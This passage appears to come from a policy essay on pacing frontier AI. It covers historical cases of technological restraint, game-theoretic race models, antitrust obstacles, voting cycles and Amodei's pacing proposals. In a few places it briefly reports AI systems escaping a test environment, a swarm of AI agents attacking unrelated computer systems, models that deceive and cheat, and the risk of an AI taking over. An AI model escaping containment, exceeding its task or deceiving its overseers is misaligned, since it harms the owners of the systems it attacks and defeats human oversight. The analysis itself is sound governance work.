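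The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most of them agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the vast majority of this research, issued guidelines in July 1976. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For some experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

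The moratorium slowed research only briefly. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed its rules. Some had expected precautions to do serious harm. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier meeting, in 1973, that they would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer.

Berg (2004) argues in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that Asilomar succeeded mainly because the scientists doing the work drew attention to its risks themselves, at some personal sacrifice. They also reached a decision before a permanent opposition could form, and NIH could enforce it simply by withholding funding. The scientists were acting partly in their own interest. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's admission that researchers feared a public debate would end in "crippling restrictions".

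The work had already attracted commercial interest. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech followed in 1976. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that even private companies that took no NIH money have complied with the guidelines. But Berg doubts that the same method would settle later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells, because economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreement now get in the way. Both are common in disputes over AI too. The case also doesn't show how long scientists would have held back if the experiments had turned out to be dangerous.

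Human cloning has remained undone for much longer. After researchers in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* reviews the magazine *Wired*'s coverage from the time. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote there that cloning was inevitable and that "If I don't do it, someone else will." The February 2001 cover announced that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The head of one cloning company thought it had probably happened already, because it was "too bloody easy".

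Human cloning still hadn't happened when Karpf was writing in 2024. In his view, the predictions assumed a rogue genius, whereas real research takes a laboratory, a lot of money and a team whose members would all have to deceive an ethics board and risk their careers. He also mentions that Dolly took 277 attempts, which suggests that technical difficulty helped prevent it. The slow payoff that Barnett and colleagues point to probably helped too. Still, Seed's argument was almost word for word the one people now make about AI, and it has been wrong about cloning for a quarter of a century.

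After the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared, a group of scientists that included veterans of the Asilomar conference called for a voluntary ban on genetic changes that children would inherit. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. The scientists' appeal did not stop him, and he needed only fairly ordinary equipment, but his sentence gave others a good reason not to copy him.

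### One technology, opposite decisions

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of a costly refusal. According to AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), France responded to the 1973 oil crisis by switching most of its electricity to nuclear, without a public or parliamentary debate, and got 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants fifty years later. Italy held a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A pro-nuclear government, which estimated that the closures had cost over €50 billion, then began planning new plants. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

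Germany also decided to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima, and closed its last plants in April 2023. AI Impacts cites work by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha on the effects of closing the first half of the country's nuclear plants. They estimate that each year the closures added $1.6 billion to the cost of producing electricity, caused another $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to 1,100 more deaths from air pollution, while avoiding nuclear waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion.

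Opponents of nuclear power in the United States never won a national vote against it, but they stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. Similar local campaigns grew into national organisations. Regulators also kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023, American utilities had completed or nearly completed only two of the reactors begun after 1978.

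AI Impacts estimates that more favorable rules could have let nuclear power replace coal for a fifth of American electricity, saving about $16 billion and up to 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas instead would have saved about 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money. Its researchers are unsure whether opponents deliberately used the rules to stop construction or whether regulators had no reason to care about the cost. If the cause was regulators' indifference, the United States gave up new reactors without collectively deciding to.

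The refusal of nuclear power also reinforced itself. Builders normally learn to make a thing more cheaply as they make more of it, and reactor builders did so until about 1970. When construction slowed, they learned more slowly, so nuclear power stayed expensive and fewer people wanted it.

Barnett and colleagues are not persuaded by these examples. In a passage that Drago quotes, they argue that it's easy to hold back a technology when substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price, and people without nuclear power could burn coal, oil or gas. They think nuclear weapons are the real test, because no substitute comes close. The point about substitutes is a good one, since Germans and Italians still had electricity after giving up nuclear power.

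### Weapons that countries gave up

The record on nuclear weapons is less one-sided than Barnett and colleagues suggest. In *Paths Untaken*, Maas (2022) counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Those decisions left the countries that made them without nuclear weapons, but only limited the number of nuclear powers in the world, which is now nine.

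Maas, a legal scholar, also lists weapons that no country ended up with. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radioactive powder. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas's most famous example is older. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns are said to have banned firearms for 250 years, though historians dispute how far they gave up guns rather than just controlling who had them. In some of these cases it is hard to know how much anyone lost, since a country that already has hydrogen bombs gains little from a bomb that could destroy a continent.

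The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on 26 March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, and 188 states have joined. Imperiale and Casadevall report that in its first fifty years there was no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. But Grace wonders whether biological weapons are simply not very useful, since a disease can spread back to the army that released it.

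The convention has no provisions for verification, partly because a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from an ordinary one. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway, which Russia admitted only in 1992. AI Impacts gives this as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. The convention survived, perhaps because the secret programme never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage over countries that had nuclear weapons.

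### How frontier AI compares

Several features might explain why some of these refusals lasted and others didn't. Very roughly, the cases compare with frontier AI as follows.

| | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Human cloning | Nuclear power | Geoengineering | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable actors** | A small research field, mostly with one funder | Specialist laboratories in many countries | Dozens of countries | Any large country | Many countries | A few companies, nearly all in two countries |
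| **Advantage forgone** | Some months of research | Small for decades | Billions of dollars a year for a large country | Trillions a year worldwide, but not yet | Doubtful | Very large and quick |
| **Ease of verification** | Fair, since the funder could ask | Poor | Very good | Good at full scale | Very poor | Good for chips, poor for what they compute |
| **Substitute** | Safer experiments | Other fertility treatments | Coal, gas, wind and sun | Cutting emissions | Other weapons | Existing AI, unless a rival has something better |
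| **Visible harm** | None | Failed animal clones | Famous accidents | None | Rare but dreaded | Alarming incidents, no catastrophe |

Relatively few actors develop frontier AI, which should make it easier to restrain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a short pause in the United States alone could achieve something, because most frontier development takes place there. China's laboratories would matter more the longer the pause lasted.

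AI is also easier to monitor than biology, because it needs large data centres and only a few suppliers make the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a scheme in which governments would track the production of AI chips and gather every large cluster of them into monitored data centres. But a data centre's purpose may be harder to identify than that of a half-built reactor. AI Impacts warns that it may be difficult to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.

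Undetected cheating could also matter much more with AI than it did with biological weapons. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that two countries can keep an agreement to hold back AI only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A government that fears it would discover such an advance too late to respond has a reason to cheat first.

People who gave up the next AI model could use the current one as a substitute. The scheme in *The Closing Window* would let them keep running existing systems, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would also allow narrow systems for biology and medicine. A hospital might hardly notice the difference, but an army would if its enemy had a better model.

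The nuclear case suggests that visible harm can change politics quickly and out of proportion to the damage. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident led Germany to abandon nuclear power. AI Impacts finds that opponents of nuclear power and of challenge trials still cite disasters from decades ago. A frightening accident with AI might have a similar effect, but nobody can plan on that, and people might not be able to recover from the accident.

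### Whether the cases carry over

AI differs most from these cases in how much its builders stand to gain, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt its own findings. Cleaner air and a cooler planet are worth a great deal, but no company could have collected most of that value, so it is unclear how strongly anyone was tempted. An AI company can charge for its product. One commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger, adds that a developer can train and release a system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Maas similarly notes that many of the projects governments cancelled promised no profit until the end of a long and uncertain effort, whereas AI pays its developers at every stage.

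Another weakness is that the project found its cases by brainstorming about resisted technologies, so its list is biased toward technologies that somebody resisted. Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions had the opposite bias. Neither list can show how often restraint succeeds, which would require counting all the technologies that once looked tempting.

Maas thinks societies have shown more restraint over technology than people expect. People remember the weapons that were built and overlook the ones that were cancelled, and historians may assume that a cancelled project would never have worked. In one odd case, hardly anyone in England built mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas may be right that restraint is undercounted, but nobody can say by how much without a full list of cases.

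These cases refute the claim that people never turn down a useful technology, but they can't show that people are likely to turn down AI. Maas himself thinks AI lacks many of the features that made restraint possible with other technologies. AI also offers larger and faster benefits to the people who would have to refuse it than any technology in the table did.

AI may also need stricter restraint than nuclear power did. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so a country that builds half as many removes about half the danger. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a refusal as successful as the one against nuclear power would not be enough. Italy could do without nuclear power while France kept its reactors, but a superintelligence built in France might endanger Italy even if Italy had refused to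 build one.

Heninger is more hopeful in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because the first inventor needs capital, educated people and a stable legal system, while those who copy it already know it works. This supports his view that existing institutions can hold a technology back for a long time. It also means restraint has to come early. Governments could use laws to stop companies from building a new kind of system, but they would struggle to recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

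Several of the refusals were only delays. The gene-splicing moratorium ended within a year, and the taboo on geoengineering research eventually ended too. This is discouraging for people who want AI never to exceed human abilities, but many who want to slow AI down only want time to learn how to control it. Grace complains that others treat any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all.

The value of a delay depends on what people learn in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later, which is valuable if the technology turns out to be dangerous and nobody can undo it. But waiting delays the benefits, and people can learn some things only by building the technology. The paper argues that the 2023 call to pause the training of large AI systems was premature,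 because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. After Asilomar, scientists avoided part of this dilemma by continuing their experiments with weakened bacteria in laboratories with stricter safeguards. AI developers don't yet have equally reliable containment, as OpenAI found when its models escaped from their test environment in July 2026.

A long delay would also get harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 of the same chips in five years, and inspectors could easily miss a cluster that small. *The Closing Window* therefore proposes restricting some AI research as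 well as chips. Governments would then have to monitor what researchers are working on, a task much closer to the one at which biological weapons inspectors failed.

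## How free choices can produce an outcome that no one chose

Italy could give up nuclear power because a referendum decided for the whole country, and in the 1970s a single funder could hold most American gene-splicing researchers to the same rules. No one has comparable control over the frontier AI companies. Each chooses its own speed, and the best speed for each depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, shows how companies can all end up racing even when each is free to slow down and would like everyone to do so.

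### Two companies that would both rather slow down

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pace their research or race. The table shows one company's payoff, or how much it likes each outcome, all things considered. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival paces, the company can take the market by racing, and gets 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, the company can avoid losing the market by racing too, and gets 2 instead of 1. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by pacing. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

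An executive in this position could have paced and accepted a payoff of 1, so she would be wrong, strictly speaking, to say that competition left her no choice. But neither company could have got the payoff of 3 by itself. Each took a step it could have refused, and together they reached an outcome that both like less than another available one.

A promise to pace would not help, since each company would still gain by breaking it. A fine of more than one point for racing would help, because each company would then do better by pacing, whatever its rival did. Both companies would have reason to welcome the fine as long as it applied to both.

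Now suppose the companies feel differently about winning a race.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 4 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

A company now prefers to pace if it expects its rival to pace, but it still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. If it thinks the rival will pace with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so pacing is better when *p* is more than one half. This is an *assurance game*. Whether the two companies both pace or both race depends on whether they trust each other, since their preferences are the same in either case. A believable promise to pace is therefore very useful, because it raises *p*.

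### What the companies would have to believe

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game if the companies come to think that a race could ruin the winner along with everyone else. If the payoffs are otherwise the same, but racing by one company or both has a chance *d* of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, then racing against a rival that paces is worth 4(1 − *d*). That is less than the 3 from pacing alongside it once *d* is above 25%. But if the rival is racing, the danger exists whatever the company does, and racing is still worth twice as much as pacing. Above 25%, then, each company does best by doing what its rival does.

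Pacing can be better even against a rival that races, if a second racer adds a lot to the danger. If the chance of disaster is 30% with one racer and 70% with two, a company whose rival races expects 0.7 from pacing and 0.6 from racing, so it no longer needs assurance that the rival will pace.

A company that believes AI is dangerous will still race unless it also believes that a disaster would hit the company itself, that going slower would make one less likely, and that its own precautions are not good enough to let it race safely. Both companies will hold back only if the rival believes these things too. If one company puts the chance of disaster at 50% and the other at 5%, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too.

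*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a similar game in which a player who develops AI unsafely may lose all its winnings. When players are limited to being always safe or always unsafe, the stable outcomes depend on the maximum risk of that loss. Below 51.5%, the only stable outcome is that both players are unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only stable outcome is that both are safe. In between, either outcome is stable. These thresholds come from invented payoffs and would change with different ones.

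Fear of losing, by contrast, discourages pacing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that people may try to avoid losing sovereignty or their market first, because that loss seems certain and immediate while an AI disaster seems only possible and some way off. In the assurance game above, a company had to be more than 50% sure that its rival would pace before it was worth pacing too. If pacing alone gave it a payoff of −5 instead of 1, it would have to be more than 87.5% sure. Between armed states, the same fear can motivate *preventive war*, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

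### A race in which safety costs speed

Real companies also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for any number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. That first AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

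A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, a team can gain very little by skimping on safety.

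In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and lower safety makes that win riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they take full precautions.

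Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability, and in which every team knows everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
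| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The teams gain nothing from the danger they create. Five teams with full enmity that know nothing about their capabilities each have a one in five chance of winning, whether they are all careful or all cut corners equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, gives a formula for a team's expected payoff. In this example, the payoff falls from 0.2 under complete safety to 0.08 in the race. All five teams would be better off if someone forced them all to be careful.

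Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes things worse. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, because it will probably lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team also gambles if another is close behind.

The model is simplified in that teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other, negotiate or quit. They all feel the same enmity, and none would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention several possible refinements, such as uncertainty about how safe a team's AI is. Perhaps their most generous assumption is that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, a team that gives up its lead to be careful may still cause a disaster.

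### Races in which the runners can see each other

Two models from autumn 2026 drop some of these assumptions and lead to different conclusions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow as AI gets further ahead of safety research.

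The firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high, even without any law or agreement. In between, they may do either, as in the assurance game. A firm that is ahead in a dangerous situation has little reason to go further, because it would mostly endanger its own profits, so it pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing more likely. The firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to other people.

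So rivalry does not always lead to a race, even among selfish firms. But in the model, firms will race if the danger is too low to worry them and still too high for everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Information about rivals therefore helps firms hold back, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. The two results are compatible. Each team in the 2013 model makes a single irrevocable choice, so it can use what it learns about its rivals only to decide how much risk to take. When firms can respond later, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, one can slow down on the understanding that it will speed up again if its rival cheats, but it has to be able to see what the rival is doing. AI companies make new decisions every month, so the later model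 seems closer to their situation, which is a reason for them to be open about what they are using internally.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the difference between racing and coordinating. In its scenario, three labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff and gives no weight to anyone else, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The labs' owners would therefore be much better off themselves if all three went slower.

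These numbers describe a scenario and shouldn't be read as estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the competition so that the racing labs would put half their compute into research. He attributes the gap in the chance of catastrophe to the labs' competition for a commercial prize and to each lab ignoring most of the danger its speed creates for the others. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Removing the prize second closes less of it. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap, or 44% in the less dangerous case.

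In Gan's model, if one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way, whereas the inevitability thesis suggests they would fill the gap. The lab's restraint therefore does some good, but much less than a rule for everyone would. The labs would slow all the way if each published its findings at once, because then none could get ahead. In practice, as Gan points out, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

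### What people inside the companies say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes this problem in their own industry. It warns that AI capabilities may soon grow faster than people can understand or control them, and that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

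The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and that it did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

People who help set a company's pace are well placed to know what keeps it fast. But competition is also a convenient excuse for anyone who wants to keep doing dangerous, well-paid work, and signing the statement committed nobody to anything. The statement is good evidence that many insiders believe they are in a race they would rather avoid, but weaker evidence that they would slow down if their rivals did.

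The effect of such a statement depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma it achieves nothing, because a company that expects its rivals to pace can gain even more by racing. In an assurance game, where each company prefers to pace if the others do, it might lead them to pace. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Companies that are each waiting for a sign from the others lack *common knowledge*, which is something that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know.

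Amodei published his proposal for pacing on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly said they agreed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan observes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." With the government's help, the companies could evidently reach an agreement as long as it did not limit their speed.

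### One optimist is enough

Even when nobody is competing, a group can get an outcome that most of its members reject. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group whose members all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether some action would be good. Any of them can take the action alone, so if it is harmful, one person who misjudges it is enough to cause the harm.

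One of their examples is the rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced it in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants became the country's most hated pest.

If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of going ahead by mistake, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose five labs could each build a disastrous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one builds it is 41%. If they face three such decisions, that chance rises to 79%, even though each lab makes the right decision nine times out of ten.

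The lab that goes ahead tends to be the one that most underestimates the danger. This is worse than picking a lab at random, and it happens even if the labs' estimates are unbiased on average.

The 41% chance holds only if the labs make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, because they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all five always made the same judgment, the chance would be only 10%. Competition could raise it again, because an unsure lab may go ahead once it sees that another has.

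Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse. When everyone has to agree, as with the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, a single party can wrongly block an action. If a pacing agreement needed all five labs, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it would fail 41% of the time. Zuckerberg may honestly believe that a coordinated slowdown would do harm, and he may be right. But his refusal would block any agreement that needed every large company, whether he was right or wrong.

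One remedy is for the labs to share their evidence, though people often still disagree afterwards. Another is for each lab to ask what it should think if it were the only one in favour, since the others' reluctance would be a sign that it may have made a mistake. In one of the paper's worked examples, if only one person can act, they should go ahead if the action looks even slightly beneficial. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

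*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes a kinder view of people who act without permission. The model partly supports this view, because a good action is more likely to happen when several people could take it, even if most of them are too timid. But a lab that waits unnecessarily can still build its system later, and it may not get a second chance if it builds one that can't be controlled. That is a good reason for labs to listen to each other about superintelligence in particular, but a lab that defers loses ground to its competitors, so good intentions alone may not be enough.

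### The law against agreeing

The obvious way out of a prisoner's dilemma is a binding agreement, but American antitrust law makes it hard for companies to reach one, and for a good reason. Companies that want to fix prices are in a prisoner's dilemma too. They would all profit from keeping prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the others. The law forbids them to agree on prices because customers are better off when they compete. An agreement to slow down AI looks much like price fixing, but its defenders say that customers, along with everyone else, would be in danger if it failed.

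On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing the essay, and that a slowdown would leave subscribers with less for their money. They say the coordination began with the July statement. The plaintiffs are therefore using as evidence the same signatures that might reassure companies in an assurance game.

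The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that a company may decide to slow down by itself, though in the race models individual restraint achieves the least. They also accept that the companies may ask for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. The plaintiffs still have to convince a court that several executives who praised the same essay had made an agreement.

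Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies needn't wait for one before starting work on safety. Some senators had tried to provide one, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, Huamani reports. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce antitrust law. Giving his personal opinion, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

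An exemption may not be necessary. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that the risk of an investigation may deter labs even from clearly beneficial collaboration. An article in Lawfare suggests that the enforcement agencies could announce that they will judge honest safety research by the rule of reason, or that Congress could protect such research by law, as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks.

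Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that keep competitors out. Another cited a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers and doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. If that expert is right, the rule of reason could easily permit joint testing, but it would be a poor defence for an agreement to slow down, because slowing down is the harm to competition that a court would look for.

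A government could still set the pace itself. Companies that all obey the same law don't have to agree with each other, but someone has to choose that law.

### Why a vote might not settle it

Suppose a country can let companies race, make them pace their research, or stop the development of more capable AI. Its voters fall into three blocs of equal size. Accelerationists think AI should advance as fast as possible. Gradualists want it to advance slowly, but would rather stop than race. Abolitionists want to stop, but would rather let companies race than make them pace their research.

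| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerationists** | Race | Pace | Stop |
| **Gradualists** | Pace | Stop | Race |
| **Abolitionists** | Stop | Race | Pace |

In a vote between racing and pacing, racing wins because accelerationists and abolitionists prefer it. Pacing beats stopping with the votes of accelerationists and gradualists, but stopping beats racing with the votes of gradualists and abolitionists. Whatever the country chooses, two thirds of its voters would prefer the same alternative.

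A parliament could still reach a decision by voting between two of the policies and then between the winner and the third. With these blocs, the policy left out of the first vote always wins the second. The parliament would choose stopping if it first voted between racing and pacing, and racing if it first voted between pacing and stopping. The decision would be collective in the sense that it would bind everyone, but whoever set the agenda would have determined it.

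Abolitionists rank pacing last, although it seems to be a compromise between stopping and racing. This makes sense if they worry about who profits as well as about the danger. Stopping removes the danger and leaves the leading companies nothing new to sell. A race is dangerous, but newcomers can compete in it. An abolitionist might see pacing as a cartel in which today's leaders use safety rules as an excuse to keep everyone else out, while the AI keeps getting more dangerous.

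Many people share that suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", and a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports a similar view in the Trump administration. Sharing the suspicion doesn't mean they would choose a halt, or prefer a race over pacing by a public agency. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, came closer to combining the two fears when he told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the leading companies control its safety.

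The cycle disappears if everyone thinks only about speed. The three policies then lie on a single scale from fast to slow, and each voter likes a policy less the further it is from her favourite. An abolitionist would have to put pacing second, because it is closer to stopping than racing is. Pacing would then beat racing with the votes of gradualists and abolitionists, and it would still beat stopping. Whenever opinions fit on one scale like this, the middle voter's favourite policy can defeat any other.

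Real blocs are unlikely to be equal, and there is no cycle if more than half of the voters share a ranking. But the example suggests that pacing could lose to a policy that most people find more dangerous if supporters of pacing don't address the suspicion of a cartel. If a public body set the pace and left room for new companies, some abolitionists might move pacing up to second place, and pacing would then beat both alternatives.

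## How far the pace can be slowed

A company or public body that wants to slow frontier AI could limit the compute that goes into research, or limit the use of the AI models that do much of that research. It could also hold back the next model until its developer shows that it is safe. The most drastic option is for everyone to stop. People who have tried to estimate the effects mostly find that the gentler measures would delay progress by weeks or months, while many supporters of pacing hope for years.

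### Amodei's two essays

Amodei gave two reasons when he proposed pacing in September 2026. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

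Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the idea first attracted attention, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year weren't capable of much deception or cheating, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the danger by spending that time on *alignment*, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend.

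Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and speed limits, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November, he outlined a law that would add risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

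The first two reasons also count against pacing, though less strongly, since a developer that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up and delays the benefits. Amodei's case for pacing therefore depends on the United States having a long enough lead to give some of it up. He thinks it does, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Mowshowitz is less convinced by the third reason. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

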